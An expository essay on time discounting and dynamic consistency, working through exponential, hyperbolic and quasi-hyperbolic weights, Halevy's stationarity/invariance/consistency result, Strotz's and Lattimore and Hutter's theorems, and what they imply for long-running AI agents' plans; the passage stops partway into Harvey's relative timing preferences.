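# Dynamic consistency under non-constant discounting, and what it implies for the plans of AI agents

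## What discounting is and how it can make a plan change

An intertemporal choice is a choice between outcomes that arrive at different times, such as a small payment now and a larger one next month. Most people, and most other animals, would rather have the same reward sooner than later. Economists and psychologists call this discounting, meaning that an outcome counts for less the later it arrives. How quickly an outcome loses value with delay strongly affects whether an agent will still want to carry out its plan when the time comes.

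The usual model gives each future time a discount weight, a number that multiplies the value of whatever happens then. To evaluate a plan, the agent multiplies and adds:

V = D(0)·u(0) + D(1)·u(1) + D(2)·u(2) + …

Here u(t) is the value that the outcome after t periods will have when it arrives, D(t) is the discount weight for that delay, and D(0) is 1. The agent prefers the plan with the largest V. For example, the weights for today, tomorrow and the day after might be 1, 0.9 and 0.8. A plan worth 10 today and nothing later then scores 10, while a plan worth 6 on each of the next two days scores 5.4 + 4.8 = 10.2, so the agent prefers the second plan. If the weights fall faster, to 0.8 and 0.6, the second plan scores 8.4 and the agent prefers the first.

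The economist Paul Samuelson set out this model in 1937, using one particular family of weights, but he called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum (quoted in Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's 2002 review, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*). Economists adopted the model anyway, partly because it resembles compound interest. It treats each period separately, so last night's Italian dinner has no effect on whether to eat Thai tonight. It also uses a single weight to combine several reasons for caring less about a later outcome, including a bare preference for having things soon, doubt that the outcome will arrive at all, and an expectation that tastes will have changed by then. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" for the bare preference and "time discounting" for all the reasons together. The distinction matters in practice because experience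 can settle a doubt but has no bearing on a bare preference for the present.

### Three discount curves

Samuelson's weights were exponential:

D(t) = δ^t, with δ between 0 and 1.

Each further period of delay multiplies the weight on an outcome by the same factor δ. With δ = 0.99 per day, the weight is 0.99 after one day, 0.90 after ten, 0.74 after thirty and 0.37 after a hundred. On a graph, the weight slopes down gently, falling each day by one per cent of its current value.

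Psychologists mostly work with the hyperbolic form:

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k above 0.

The constant k sets how steeply the weight falls with delay. With k = 0.2 per day, the weight is 0.83 after one day, 0.33 after ten, 0.14 after thirty and 0.05 after a hundred. The first day of delay reduces the value by 17 per cent, the thirty-first reduces what remains by 2.8 per cent, and the hundred-and-first reduces it by 0.9 per cent, slightly less than the exponential agent above loses every day. So an agent with these weights is very impatient about delays over the next few days but quite patient about one more day's delay in the distant future.

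Economists more often use the quasi-hyperbolic form, which keeps the convenient algebra of exponential discounting and adds one kink:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every t from 1 onwards, with β below 1.

With β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, the weight is 0.79 after one day, 0.72 after ten, 0.59 after thirty and 0.29 after a hundred. It falls by about a fifth on the first day and then by one per cent a day, like the exponential curve. The factor β represents present bias, an added weight on immediate outcomes that disappears when both options being compared lie in the future.

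### One hundred dollars or a hundred and ten

Suppose someone prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, because ten more dollars seems worth one more day of waiting. Thirty days pass and nothing unexpected happens. The choice is now between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow, and the same person takes the 100.

Hyperbolic weights can produce this reversal. For simplicity, let value be proportional to dollars. Thirty days beforehand, the larger payment is worth more if 110/(1 + 31k) > 100/(1 + 30k). This simplifies to 10 + 200k > 0, which holds for every positive k. On the thirtieth day, the smaller payment is worth more if 100 > 110/(1 + k). This holds whenever k is above 0.1 per day, so any such k gives the reversal.

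Exponential discounting cannot make a person change their choice between 100 on day 30 and 110 on day 31 as the dates approach. With a daily discount factor of δ, the person compares 100·δ^30 with 110·δ^31 on day 0. Dividing both by δ^30 leaves 100 against 110δ, which is the same comparison the person faces on day 30. If δ is above 10/11 (about 0.909), the person prefers to wait for the 110 both times. If δ is below 10/11, the person is impatient enough to prefer the 100 both times.

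| Weights (per day) | 100 in 30 days | 110 in 31 days | 100 today | 110 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 | 74.0 | 80.6 | 100 | 108.9 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.90 | 4.24 | 4.20 | 100 | 99.0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 100 | 91.7 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.8, δ = 0.99 | 59.2 | 64.4 | 100 | 87.1 |

The hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents change their minds at different times. With k = 0.2, the hyperbolic agent values both payments at 50 when the 100 dollars are five days away, and after that it prefers the smaller one. The quasi-hyperbolic agent drops the plan only on the thirtieth day, when the 100 dollars are available immediately.

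A k of 0.1 per day is steep, since it halves the value of a reward ten days away. Frederick and colleagues report a 1981 experiment in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money in a month would be as good as 15 dollars now, and the median answer was 20 dollars. A hyperbola fitted to that answer alone has a k of about 0.011 per day, far too small to produce the 110/100 reversal. Quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.998 fit the same answer (15 dollars now against 19.90 in a month) and do produce the reversal. So measuring how impatient someone is over one interval doesn't show whether that person's plans will change. Cheung (2024) makes a similar point about experiments in *Time Preference*, an overview of how researchers measure discounting, writing that exponential patience predicts how far-sighted people are in general but has no specific implication for temptation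 or self-control.

The studies behind the 110/100 story asked people in one sitting what they would choose between today and tomorrow, and what they would choose between day 30 and day 31, as Frederick and colleagues point out in a footnote. They found a static reversal, meaning that people's ranking changed when both options moved in time and the person stayed put. People often tell the story as if experimenters had observed a dynamic reversal, in which a person reaches the later date and rejects the earlier choice. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), for instance, write in *Time Consistent Discounting* that many people reverse their preference 30 days later, but the experiment they cite is one of these single-sitting studies. Inferring a dynamic reversal from a static one requires an assumption about what happens to the weights as the days pass.

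### Weights that restart and weights that keep to the date

This assumes that the agent measures delay from the time of each decision. On day 0, the weight 1/(1 + 0.2t) applies to an outcome t days after day 0, and on day 30 it applies to an outcome t days after day 30. Such weights are delay-based, meaning that they depend only on the time between the evaluation and the outcome. An agent could instead use fixed-date weights, which it assigns to calendar dates once and keeps for all later decisions.

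Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the paper that opened this subject in economics, distinguishes between weighting a pleasure by how far away it is and weighting it by its calendar date. His example is a glass of champagne next September 26. If the drinker gives it a certain weight because the date is many weeks away, that weight will probably rise as the date approaches, but if the weight comes from September 26 being the drinker's birthday, it stays the same. Strotz remarks that earlier economists had mostly overlooked this distinction because it makes no difference in a theory where the present date never moves.

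The reversal in the 110/100 choice disappears if the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 keeps its day-0 weights for good, which are 1/7 for day 30 and 1/7.2 for day 31. When day 30 comes, it still compares 100/7 = 14.3 with 110/7.2 = 15.3, so it waits for the larger payment as planned. The curve is the same hyperbola as before, but only the ratio of the two weights matters on day 30, and that ratio is 0.97. The agent looked very impatient on day 0, when one day's wait reduced a payment's value by 17 per cent, but it now behaves like a patient one. Lattimore and Hutter study programmed agents and call delay-based weights "sliding". They let an agent's weights change with its age for a related reason, observing that people become less short-sighted as they grow older.

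Discounting from a fixed date can make two copies of the same agent disagree. Suppose an operator starts a second copy of this agent on day 30, and the copy applies its hyperbolic discounting from its own first day. The copy will take the 100 dollars, while the original, which runs the same program and faces the same two payments on the same day, will not.

Frederick and colleagues note that even an agent that discounts exponentially every day can be inconsistent if its rate changes from one day to the next. In the table above, an agent with δ = 0.99 on day 0 plans to wait for the 110 dollars, but if its δ has fallen to 0.90 by day 30, it takes the 100. Whether a plan survives therefore depends on both the shape of the discount curve and how that curve changes over time. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, compares evaluating rewards by their delay to using a stopwatch, and treats this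 as a property to test for separately, whereas most earlier work had assumed it.

### Other reasons for dropping a plan

Someone who planned to wait for the 110 dollars and then takes the 100 may have had good reason. The payer may have begun to look unreliable, or the rent may have fallen due. The person may have stopped caring about what the extra ten dollars would buy, or may have misread the question. The choice looks the same in every case, but the discount weights didn't cause it in any of them. Strotz sets these cases aside at the start by assuming that the person's original expectations about future desires and means come true, and the plan still fails.

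Lattimore and Hutter define an agent's plan as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every history the agent might encounter. This definition, which is standard in the mathematics of programmed agents, makes it easier to separate reversals caused by discounting from responses to new information. "Wait for the 110 unless the rent falls due" is such a policy. A person who follows it and takes the 100 on learning about the rent has carried out the plan, and the day-0 self would have approved if told about the rent in advance. In a reversal caused by the discount weights, the day-0 self has already considered the same situation, with the same facts, and wanted the other action. The definition also covers changes of taste that the agent foresees, because they can enter the values u(t). It doesn't cover unforeseen changes or plain mistakes, and an observer who sees only the final choice may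 have trouble telling either from a reversal.

Doubt about the future can produce hyperbolic discounting without making an agent change its plan. Suppose an agent does not mind waiting but suspects that the offer may lapse. It believes the daily risk is constant but does not know how large it is. If its uncertainty about the risk follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2 per day, then the probability it assigns to the offer surviving t days is 1/(1 + 0.2t), which is the hyperbolic weight from before. On day 0, the agent prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days, but 100 now to 110 tomorrow, which is a static reversal. If the offer still stands on day 30, the agent infers that it is probably safe and now puts the chance of it lasting another day at 97 per cent. The agent therefore waits for the 110, as it planned. After learning, its relative weights on later dates are the same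 as if it had fixed them to the calendar on day 0. Halevy describes an everyday version, in which a student does not trust the experimenter at first but would happily wait a further week if the money were still on offer a month later.

### Software agents that carry plans

This matters for software because AI agents now work through long tasks, and they can depart from the plan each time they decide what to do next. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, rates agents by the length of task they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures that length by the time a human expert would need, which can differ a good deal from the time the agent runs. By that measure, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in March 2026, for tasks at which it succeeds half the time, and newer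 models go further. Some agents have explicit discount weights. Standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, builds in an exponential factor, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains, and a designer who uses another curve instead can work out what will happen to the plans. Nobody writes such weights into the instructions of a typical language-model agent, so researchers have to infer them from its choices, if it has stable weights at all. The evidence therefore includes theorems about weights, experiments with people, proofs and simulations for programmed learners, questionnaires that ask language models about dated payments, and records of what agents do over many steps. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) records models' choices in a game where they can claim a small reward at any of twenty steps or wait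 for a larger one. An agent that takes the small reward at step twelve may have discounted the larger one, or it may have lost track of its instructions, which is closer to what researchers call goal drift.

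## When preferences over time stay consistent

Two agents with the same discount curve on day 0 can choose differently on day 30, so a test for consistency has to compare an agent's preferences on different days. Halevy gives the agent a separate ranking of dated rewards for each day on which it might decide, where a dated reward (x, t) is a payment of x on day t.

### Three properties, any two of which give the third

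Suppose an agent can decide on an earlier day τ or a later day τ′, and let x and y be payments that arrive after delays of a and b days. Write ~ for indifference. Each of these statements may be true or false of the agent:

- A: on day τ, (x, τ + a) ~ (y, τ + b).
- B: on day τ, (x, τ′ + a) ~ (y, τ′ + b).
- C: on day τ′, (x, τ′ + a) ~ (y, τ′ + b).

In the 110/100 example, A is about choosing on day 0 between today and tomorrow, B is about choosing on day 0 between day 30 and day 31, and C is about choosing between those same two dates once day 30 has come. The definitions then compare the statements in pairs:

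- **Stationarity**: A is true exactly when B is. The payments move and the agent stays put.
- **Time invariance**: A is true exactly when C is. The payments and the agent move together.
- **Time consistency**: B is true exactly when C is. The agent moves and the payments stay put.

Each property must hold for all payments, delays and decision days. Halevy states the definitions in terms of indifference to keep them short. If the agent also prefers more money to less and earlier payments to later ones, the same properties hold for strict preferences.

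Halevy's proposition is that any two of the properties imply the third. Stationarity means that A agrees with B, time invariance that A agrees with C, and time consistency that B agrees with C. If any two of these hold, A, B and C all agree, so the third holds too.

An agent therefore can't have exactly two of the properties, so it has all three, just one, or none. Since the one can be any of the three, Gerber and Rohde (2013) count five types of agent in *Weighted Temporal Utility*. The table shows what each of the three one-property types does with the 100 and 110 dollars.

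| Agent | Day 0: today or tomorrow | Day 0: day 30 or day 31 | Day 30: today or tomorrow | Its one property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2, delay-based weights | takes 100 | plans to wait for 110 | takes 100 | Time invariance |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2, fixed-date weights | takes 100 | plans to wait for 110 | waits for 110 | Time consistency |
| Exponential, δ = 0.99 on day 0 and 0.90 on day 30 | waits for 110 | plans to wait for 110 | takes 100 | Stationarity |

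The agent with delay-based hyperbolic weights is time invariant because its weights depend only on how far off each payment is, so it chooses between today and tomorrow the same way on day 30 as on day 0. The agent with fixed-date weights keeps its plan, but someone who watched only its choices between today and tomorrow would see it become more patient over the month. The exponential agent whose rate changes with age applies a constant discount rate at any one time, so no questionnaire it fills in on day 0 could reveal that it will drop the plan.

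A hyperbolic agent that restarts its clock and whose k also changes with age has none of the properties. Three yes-or-no choices like those in the table couldn't show this, because at least two of the answers must match. An experimenter would have to find the smallest later amount the agent would accept in place of 100 dollars in each case, and show that all three amounts differ.

Preferences can be consistent without being stationary even when a person discounts exponentially. Someone who is short of cash until tomorrow's payday may prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, prefer 110 on day 31 to 100 on day 30, and still prefer to wait when day 30 comes. Gerber and Rohde model such cases by letting the value of a payment depend on how much the person already expects to be spending when it arrives. These preferences violate time invariance because day 0 falls just before payday and day 30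 does not.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses a similar case in *Time consistency and stationarity* to object to how economists read Halevy's result. Imagine someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not on two days running. They had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow and know that they will have some in nine days. They want wine today but don't want it in ten days, which violates stationarity. When the tenth day comes they still don't want it, so they are consistent. As Halevy's proposition implies, they violate time invariance, yet their tastes haven't changed. Schwarz concludes that a preference between isolated dated rewards makes sense only if what happens on the surrounding days doesn't matter, and that Halevy is wrong to say that his own paper doesn't assume this.

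This objection doesn't affect the proof, which uses only the three definitions. But Schwarz is right about how to interpret them. Time invariance is much stronger than the assumption that an agent's basic tastes stay the same, because it also rules out any response to what the agent did yesterday or expects to do tomorrow.

### Strotz's theorem

Strotz asked in 1955 when a consumer who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. The consumer has a fixed stock to use up over some period and weights the pleasure of consumption at each date by how far that date is from the present. The best plan makes the weighted value of one more unit of consumption equal at every date, since otherwise the consumer could gain by moving a unit from one date to another. The plan's split of consumption between two future dates therefore depends on the ratio of their weights. The consumer will keep to that split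 later only if the ratio stays the same as both dates get closer.

When weights depend only on delay, preferences stay consistent only if D(t) = δ^t. Today, the weight on day 31 relative to day 30 is D(31)/D(30). On day 30, it is D(1)/D(0). These ratios must be equal, and the same must hold for every pair of dates and every day of reconsideration, so each further day of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor, δ. Strotz calls this the "harmony case" and gives the example that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 must be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

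The theorem restricts only the part of the weighting that depends on distance in time. Strotz also lets the value of consumption depend on its calendar date, as with the birthday champagne, so the combined weights need not be exponential. Suppose an agent on day τ multiplies the value of an outcome on day t by δ^(t−τ), as the theorem requires, and the value itself contains a date factor of δ^(−t)/(1 + 0.2t). The δ^t terms cancel, leaving δ^(−τ)/(1 + 0.2t). On any given day δ^(−τ) is the same for every outcome, so the agent ranks plans as if it had fixed-date hyperbolic weights. Drouhin (2019), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, makes this point in general form and calls the exponential in Strotz's result a "mathematical artefact".

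### What Koopmans, Fishburn and Rubinstein assumed

A second line of work also arrives at exponential weights, starting from assumptions about a single moment of choice. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences over infinite consumption programmes to show that impatience follows logically from simple postulates, at least for broad classes of programmes. One postulate is stationarity, applied to whole programmes. If two programmes begin with the same outcome, the agent ranks them as it would if that outcome were dropped and everything after it moved one period earlier.

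Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired technical gaps in Koopmans's analysis. Koopmans never specified which programmes the agent has to be able to rank, and applying the axioms to all programmes unintentionally puts a ceiling on how valuable any outcome can be. In the corrected theorem, an agent discounts exponentially if and only if it satisfies some technical conditions and two substantial axioms: stationarity, and a requirement that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what happens afterwards. One technical condition is that a sufficiently remote future makes little difference to any preference.

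If the agent adds up weighted values as in the formula for V, stationarity requires each discount weight to be a constant multiple of the one before. Putting a shared outcome in front of two programmes delays everything else by one period, so D(1), D(2), D(3) and so on now weight what D(0), D(1), D(2) and so on weighted before. The ranking stays the same for every pair of programmes only if the new weights are proportional to the old ones, which means D(t+1) = δ·D(t) for some constant δ.

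Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982) worked with single dated rewards, which suit experiments better than programmes do. In *Choice Over Time*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) set out Fishburn and Rubinstein's axioms for gains. The agent can rank all dated rewards without cycles, prefers more to less and sooner to later, and satisfies stationarity. Its preferences also don't change abruptly when an amount or a date changes very slightly. Such an agent ranks rewards by δ^t·u(x) for some value function u.

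The value of δ in this theorem is arbitrary, which Manzini and Mariotti think applied researchers often miss. Squaring 0.99^t·x gives 0.9801^t·x², which ranks rewards in the same order. Someone who sees only choices between single dated rewards therefore can't tell whether the agent discounts rewards by one per cent a day and values money in proportion to the amount, or discounts them by about two per cent a day and values money in proportion to the square of the amount. To measure δ, a researcher needs an independent way to fix u.

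When Fishburn and Rubinstein replace stationarity with a weaker condition, they get the more general form D(t)·u(x), in which the discount weight D can fall in any way over time, including hyperbolically. They wrote that they knew of "no persuasive argument for stationarity as a psychologically viable assumption".

*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) shows that if an agent violates stationarity only slightly, its discount weights stay close to some exponential curve, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio between the two is small. Uncertainty about when rewards arrive makes more of a difference than these small violations. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) extends stationarity to rewards that arrive at random times and derives ways of ranking them that satisfy it but are not the usual expected value of exponentially discounted rewards.

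### How the two results became one false rule

The theorems of Koopmans, Fishburn and Rubinstein describe an agent's preferences at a single time, so they can't imply anything about whether the agent will keep a plan. Strotz's theorem is about keeping plans, but it assumes that the weights depend on distance from the present. Both kinds of theorem lead to the formula δ^t, and economists gradually combined them into the rule that any non-exponential discounting makes an agent inconsistent. The fixed-date hyperbolic agent in the table is a counterexample, since its weights are not exponential and it waits for the 110 dollars as planned.

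In the introduction to the 1955 paper, Strotz says it is "crucial to all this" that the discount applied to a future date depends on its distance from the present, not on the calendar date. Strulik (2017), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and the Time-Consistent Solution of Three Canonical Environmental Problems*, says later economists forgot this condition, and cites as an example a 2001 paper by Angeletos and colleagues, which asserts that a household with a hyperbolic discount function "will have dynamically inconsistent preferences". The philosophy paper *Temporal neutrality implies exponential temporal discounting* also reports a widespread view that violations of stationarity lead to preference reversal.

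Halevy's proposition shows that the missing premise is time invariance. For a time-invariant agent, consistency and stationarity are equivalent, so researchers who assume time invariance can test one by testing the other. Halevy thinks most of the literature made this assumption, especially the recent behavioural studies. It may often be reasonable over a few weeks, but it is less obviously so for a person over a lifetime or for an agent that keeps learning.

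The rule also fails in the other direction, because the agent in the last row of the table discounts exponentially on every day and still breaks its plan.

### The general condition

Lattimore and Hutter found a condition that covers all these cases. They let the agent use a different set of weights each day, where W(τ, t) is the weight that an agent deciding on day τ gives to a reward on day t. The agent is consistent if, in every environment, the policies that look best on any two days prescribe the same action in every situation that can arise after both days. An environment is any rule, possibly involving chance, for which rewards and observations follow from which actions.

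Their theorem is that the agent is consistent exactly when, for each decision day τ, there is a constant a(τ) such that

W(τ, t) = a(τ)·W(0, t) for every day t from τ onwards.

(Lattimore and Hutter number the days from 1, so they compare against the weights at date 1.) The weights may change from day to day as long as those on all remaining dates change by the same factor.

One half of the proof is short. If all the remaining weights double, the score of every available plan doubles too, so the same plan still has the highest score.

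For the other half, suppose the agent can choose only between a reward r₁ on day t₁ and a reward r₂ on day t₂, with the rewards set so that it is indifferent between them on day 0. A consistent agent must still be indifferent on day τ, because otherwise a tiny change to one of the rewards could make it prefer one option on day 0 and the other on day τ. So the ratio of the weights on t₁ and t₂ must be the same on both days. This holds for every pair of remaining dates, so the day-τ weights on those dates are a constant multiple of the day-0 weights.

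The same argument shows which offers will lead an inconsistent agent to break its plan. Seen from day 0, the hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 and delay-based weights wants at least 2.9 per cent extra to wait from day 30 to day 31. On day 30 itself, it wants at least 20 per cent. If the offer is between these two figures, like the 10 per cent in the 110/100 example, the agent will plan to wait and then break the plan. If the later payment were 125 dollars, the agent would plan to wait and then do so. The theorem requires agreement in every environment, so an agent that doesn't meet this condition may still carry out many plans.

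Fixed-date weights satisfy the condition trivially, with a(τ) = 1, whatever their shape. Lattimore and Hutter mention an agent that gives full weight to every day up to a known last day and none to later days. That agent is consistent, but one that always looks a fixed number of days ahead is not, because its horizon moves. The exponential agent whose δ changes from 0.99 to 0.90 also fails. Its day-0 weights fall by one per cent between day 30 and day 31, while its day-30 weights fall by ten per cent, so neither set is a constant multiple of the other.

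That failure comes from tying the new rate to the day on which the agent decides. Suppose instead that, from the start, an agent discounts by one per cent a day for dates up to day 30 and by ten per cent a day for later dates. On day 0 it compares 100 on day 30 with 110 on day 31, which is worth 0.90 × 110 = 99 in day-30 terms, and plans to take the 100. On day 30 it makes the same comparison and takes the 100, so it keeps to its plan even though its discount rate changes just as sharply.

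Strotz's theorem now follows. If the weights depend only on delay, then W(τ, t) = D(t − τ). With τ = 1, the condition becomes D(t − 1) = a(1)·D(t) for every t from 1 onwards, so each further day of delay divides the weight by a(1). Since D(0) is 1, this gives D(t) = δ^t with δ = 1/a(1). An exponential agent that measures delay from the current day gives more weight to each remaining date as the days pass, but it raises all the weights by the same factor, so its preferences among plans for those dates don't change.

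Drouhin proves a matching result in continuous time for a person who saves and spends over a lifetime. It is more general in one respect, because it doesn't assume that the agent multiplies a discount weight by a separate value. Instead it starts from a function v(c, s, t), the value that a person deciding at time t places on consuming c at time s. The person is consistent if and only if

v(c, s, t) = α(t)·w(c, s) + γ(s, t).

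The factor α(t) plays the role of Lattimore and Hutter's constant. The term γ(s, t) doesn't affect any choice because it doesn't depend on how much the person consumes. Choices depend only on w, which contains the date of consumption but not the date of decision. A person's tastes and patience can therefore vary with age in any way without making them revise their plans, provided the younger self evaluates each later age as the older self will. Drouhin gives the example of seasonal moods. Someone who enjoys spending more in summer than in winter, and knows it, will discount at a rate that rises and falls over the year but will never revise a plan because of it.

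To prove this, Drouhin compares the spending plans that a person would make at different ages, and requires them to agree for every interest rate and every amount of starting wealth. This requirement corresponds to Lattimore and Hutter's "every environment". Drouhin's model leaves out uncertainty, while Lattimore and Hutter's leaves out changes in how much a given reward is worth. Drouhin credits Burness's *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making* (1976) with an earlier, narrower version that covers only discount weights, and remarks that hardly anyone noticed it.

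### Hyperbolic weights that keep a plan

In one of Drouhin's examples, a person of age t gives consumption at age s a weight of t/s. (One equation in the paper prints the fraction upside down.) The curve is a hyperbola, and the discount rate at age s is 1/s, which falls with age. A twenty-year-old gives age 40 a weight of 1/2 and age 60 a weight of 1/3, so age 60 counts two-thirds as much as age 40. At 40, the same person gives the present a weight of 1 and age 60 a weight of 40/60, which is again two-thirds. Trade-offs under these weights depend only on the ratio of the two ages, a property close to the relative timing preferences that Charles Harvey proposed.

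Strulik uses a more flexible family in which the weight at decision time t₀ on an outcome at time t is

((1 + αt₀)/(1 + αt))^β, with β above 1.

Every planner gives the present a weight of 1, whenever they decide, and the discount rate αβ/(1 + αt) depends only on the date of the outcome. Strulik applies this to a planner who manages a renewable resource such as a fishery, and compares this planner with an exponential one who puts the same total value on a constant stream of benefits.

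A hyperbolic planner can conserve a resource in the long run despite a high initial discount rate. Take α = 0.1 and β = 2 per year. The hyperbolic planner starts with a discount rate of 20 per cent, and the matching exponential planner has a constant rate of 10 per cent. Suppose the fish stock can grow by at most 5 per cent a year. The exponential planner fishes it towards extinction because the stock's growth rate is always below the planner's discount rate. The hyperbolic planner fishes more heavily at first, but after 30 years its discount rate falls below 5 per cent and conserving the stock becomes worthwhile. In Strulik's model, the stock eventually settles at the size that gives the largest sustainable catch.

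This works only if everyone who takes over the fishery counts from the same starting year. A new government that restarts the hyperbola when it takes office returns to a discount rate of 20 per cent, and so does each successor that does the same. Strulik cites earlier work by Hepburn and colleagues, in which planners who restart their hyperbolic discounting without foreseeing the consequences can wipe out a resource they always intended to save. Strulik answers that a state can write a declining schedule of discount rates into its rules for evaluating public projects, and notes that Britain and France already use declining rates. Whether later governments would keep the starting year is a political question outside the scope of the mathematics.

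### A hazard of unknown size

Uncertainty gives an agent a natural reason to use fixed-date weights, which can otherwise look contrived because it isn't obvious why an agent should care about a date it picked long ago. For example, the patient agent whose offer might lapse at a constant but unknown daily risk gets its hyperbolic discount curve from averaging over the possible levels of that risk.

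If the hazard (the rate at which such offers lapse) is λ per day, then the offer survives for t days with probability e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting. The agent's beliefs about λ have the density (1/k)·e^(−λ/k), with mean k. Averaging the survival probability over all possible hazards gives

∫ e^(−λt)·(1/k)·e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k)/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt).

Each possible hazard rate would produce an exponential curve, but the average of these curves falls at a higher percentage rate at first than later. Offers with a high hazard rate mostly disappear in the first few days, so those that last a long time tend to be safe.

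Let k be 0.1 per day, and let the agent choose between 1 unit on day 10 and 1.07 units on day 11. On day 0 the smaller reward is worth 1/2 = 0.500 and the larger is worth 1.07/2.1 = 0.510, so the agent plans to wait. On day 10 the smaller reward is worth 1 and the larger is worth 1.07/1.1 = 0.973, so the agent now prefers the smaller one, which it can still choose. What it does next depends on whether it learns from this reversal.

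- An agent that updates on the offer's survival puts the chance of one more day at (1/2.1)/(1/2) = 0.952. Waiting is worth 1.07 × 0.952 = 1.019, against 1 for taking the reward now, so it waits as planned.
- An agent that restarts the clock uses 1/(1 + 0.1) = 0.909 instead. Waiting is worth 1.07 × 0.909 = 0.973, so it takes the smaller reward and abandons the plan.

Out of a thousand such offers, about 500 are still open on day 10 and 476 on day 11. The updating agent uses those numbers on both days. By day 10, its average estimate of the hazard has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 per day, while the other agent acts as if it had seen no evidence in those ten days.

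The updating agent divides all its day-0 weights by 1/2, the probability that the offer would last until day 10. This doubles every remaining weight, so the agent is consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's condition. The new weight on day t is (1 + 0.1 × 10)/(1 + 0.1t), which is Strulik's formula with β = 1.

Whether restarting the clock is a mistake depends on the offer. If on day 10 a new payer offers 1 unit now or 1.07 tomorrow, the agent has learned nothing about this payer's reliability, so it should discount tomorrow's payment by a factor of 0.909. Taking the 1 unit doesn't break the agent's earlier plan, because that plan was for a different offer.

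This kind of consistency doesn't depend on the hyperbolic form. Burness showed that expected-utility models of an uncertain lifetime are all consistent, whatever the risk of dying at each age. They are consistent because a survivor divides every later survival probability by the probability of having survived until now. In a separate paper on uncertain lifetimes, Halevy applies the idea to broken promises as well as deaths, and shows that a consistent decision maker may become less impatient as delays lengthen.

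Correct updating isn't enough if the agent distorts probabilities. Drouhin reports that people who distort the probabilities of survival before using them are generally inconsistent, and stay consistent only if the distortion raises each probability to a fixed power. For example, suppose someone knows that an offer has a 99 per cent chance of lasting each further day and doesn't mind waiting, but takes an extra tenth off the value of anything uncertain. On day 0, both 100 dollars on day 30 and 110 on day 31 are uncertain, so the extra tenth comes off both and the person plans to wait for the 110. On day 30, the 100 dollars are certain and the 110 are worth only 0.9 × 0.99 × 110 = 98, so the person takes the 100. An observer couldn't distinguish this from present bias, although the person has no time preference and is right about the risk.

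Averaging also produces falling discount rates in groups. Strulik describes the economist Martin Weitzman's result that if experts disagree about the right constant discount rate, the average of their discount weights falls at a declining rate. The arithmetic is the same as for the unknown hazard, with experts in place of possible hazards. But ten days passing gives the group no evidence about which expert was right, so it has to decide whether to keep its original weights or take a new average.

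Suppose a group's two members discount by factors of 0.90 and 0.99 a day, and on day 0 the group weights each date by the equal average of their discount weights. It is choosing between 1 unit on day 10 and 1.05 units on day 11. On day 0, day 11 counts 0.965 times as much as day 10, so the larger reward is worth 1.013 times the smaller and the group plans to wait. If it keeps its original weights, it still waits on day 10. By then the patient member in effect has 72 per cent of the influence, because the other member's original weights on distant dates were much smaller. If the group instead takes a new equal average on day 10, day 11 counts only 0.945 times as much as day 10, the larger reward is worth 0.992 times the smaller, and the group takes the 1 unit.

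*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) proves that preferences are consistent, though neither stationary nor time invariant, for any group whose discount weight between two dates is always a ratio of two numbers, one attached to each date. In the two-member example, keeping the plan means that a vote that was equal on day 0 is no longer equal on day 10, which the impatient member may not accept.

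## Harvey's conditions for discounting at a falling rate

Some public projects have effects that last for centuries, but an ordinary constant discount rate gives the later centuries almost no weight. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit of 2.6 million in 500 years is worth about as much as a benefit of 1 today. Critics objected that this gives future generations far too little importance. Harvey (1986) responded in *Value Functions for Infinite-Period Planning* with another way to weight future periods, which gives the distant future much more importance and is no harder to apply.

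Charles Harvey offered his models as advice for planners, not as descriptions of how people behave. The analyst asks policy-makers about a few simple trade-offs, checks whether they accept a general condition on such trade-offs, and works out what their answers imply for the complicated choices they face. Harvey explained this procedure in a companion paper on attitudes to risk, *Utility Functions for Infinite-Period Planning*, which he circulated in 1986 and published in 1988.

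### Ratios instead of differences

Harvey numbers the periods from 1, the present, and gives period t a weight a(t), with a(1) = 1. The trade-off between periods s and t is the ratio a(t)/a(s), which is how much value in period s would make up for losing one unit in period t. The companion paper sets two possible conditions side by side:

- **Pairwise invariance**: the trade-off depends only on the difference t − s.
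- **Relative timing preferences**: the trade-off depends only on the ratio t/s.

Suppose a planner judges that one unit in period 10 is worth half a unit in period 1. Under pairwise invariance, the weight halves every nine periods, so period 100 has a weight of 1/2,048. Under relative timing preferences, the weight halves each time the period number increases tenfold, so period 100 has a weight of 1/4 and period 1,000 a weight of 1/8. A planner who finds either result unacceptable has a reason to reject the condition that implies it.

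Pairwise invariance gives exponential weights, because each step of one period must multiply the weight by the same factor. To find the weights that relative timing preferences allow, write the trade-off as a function g of the ratio:

a(t)/a(s) = g(t/s).

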